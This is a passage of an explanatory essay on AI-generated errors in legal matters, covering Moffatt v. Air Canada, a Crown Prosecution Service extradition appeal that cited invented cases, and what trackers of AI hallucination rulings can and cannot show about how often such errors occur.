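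In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the person who relied on the advice won. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did, but Air Canada refused because its rules did not allow applications after the journey. The company argued that the chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

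The British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the company's website was accurate and another was not. In terms of the cost-benefit account, the tribunal made the company responsible for checking, since it wrote the rules and could check them far more easily than Moffatt could.

The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. The conversation took place in November 2022, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt also had advantages that a patient usually lacks. He learned of the mistake when the airline refused his refund, he had a screenshot of the advice, and his loss was easy to calculate.

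### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

A British case from 2026 shows how an error can get past several professionals. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, was opposing two people's appeals against extradition to Romania. Its written grounds cited two decisions that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). A junior barrister copied the citations into another document. The court had them before it when it considered whether to let the appeals go ahead, and again nobody noticed the error.

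The CPS dropped the two cases from the argument it filed in February, without explaining why. It later said the cases had probably come from AI, but blamed the reviewing lawyer's failure to check the document. The judge accepted the apology and found the mistake had not affected the result.

Each later reader had some reason to assume that somebody had already looked up the cases. After the junior barrister repeated them, they appeared in two documents, which may have made them look more reliable although no one had added any evidence.

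Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and found no concerns. The lawyer may have usually been careful, seldom used AI, or been lucky until then. The CPS could distinguish these explanations only if it knew which of the 78 cases involved AI.

People can also rely on AI without choosing to use a chatbot. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, which summarises a Guardian report, describes a senior prosecutor who cited an invented decision in detail. The decision probably came from an AI summary that appeared during a web search.

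### More than 2,000 rulings

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in France, keeps the main international list of court decisions about material made up by AI. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. The Straits Times had reported 1,600 cases in June, so the list grew by more than a third in about four months. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves.

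The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of the entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. The list also includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

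The list doesn't show how many filings lay people and lawyers each prepared with AI, so Lee warns against concluding that lay people are more than three times as likely to rely on invented cases. If lay people prepared four times as many of these filings as lawyers, the same figures would mean that they relied on invented cases at a slightly lower rate.

The overall total has the same weakness. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of filings prepared with AI if there had been 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% if there had been 10 million. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all use of AI in court filings. Some of its growth may come from wider use of AI and from judges and opponents learning to look for invented cases, even if each filing has become less likely to contain one.

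On the other hand, court documents must contain more invented cases than the list shows. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that many go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from American state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Lee makes a similar point about lower courts in Britain.

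### Errors that leave no invented case behind

An invented case is unusually easy to catch because a search of a good legal database will find nothing, and the person searching needs to know very little law to see that something is wrong. It is harder to show that AI has misread a real case, since an opponent must read the judgment and understand how it applies. Hicks describes AI's legal mistakes as ranging from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client".

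Charlotin's list had about 1,800 cases in the summer, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). Around 1,500 involved invented cases, 750 misrepresented real ones and only a little over 30 contained out-of-date advice. (One filing can contain several kinds of error.) We can't tell from these figures whether out-of-date advice is rare or just seldom noticed, because the list includes only errors that courts record. Suppose AI puts an invented case into 100 filings and a misleading account of a real one into another 100. If courts record 50 of the first kind and five of the second, invented cases will look ten times as common on the list.

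The easiest errors to catch are not necessarily the most harmful. Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which lawyers for a homeless man in London cited five cases that did not exist. The judge nevertheless thought that one of the points the fake cases were cited to support was entirely reasonable in law, and the man had by then been given somewhere to live. A real case cited to support a bad argument could do a client far more damage and never appear on any list of AI errors in court.

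Much legal advice also never comes before a judge. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that it is too late to claim back a deposit, the tenant will probably not file anything and may never find out that the advice was wrong.
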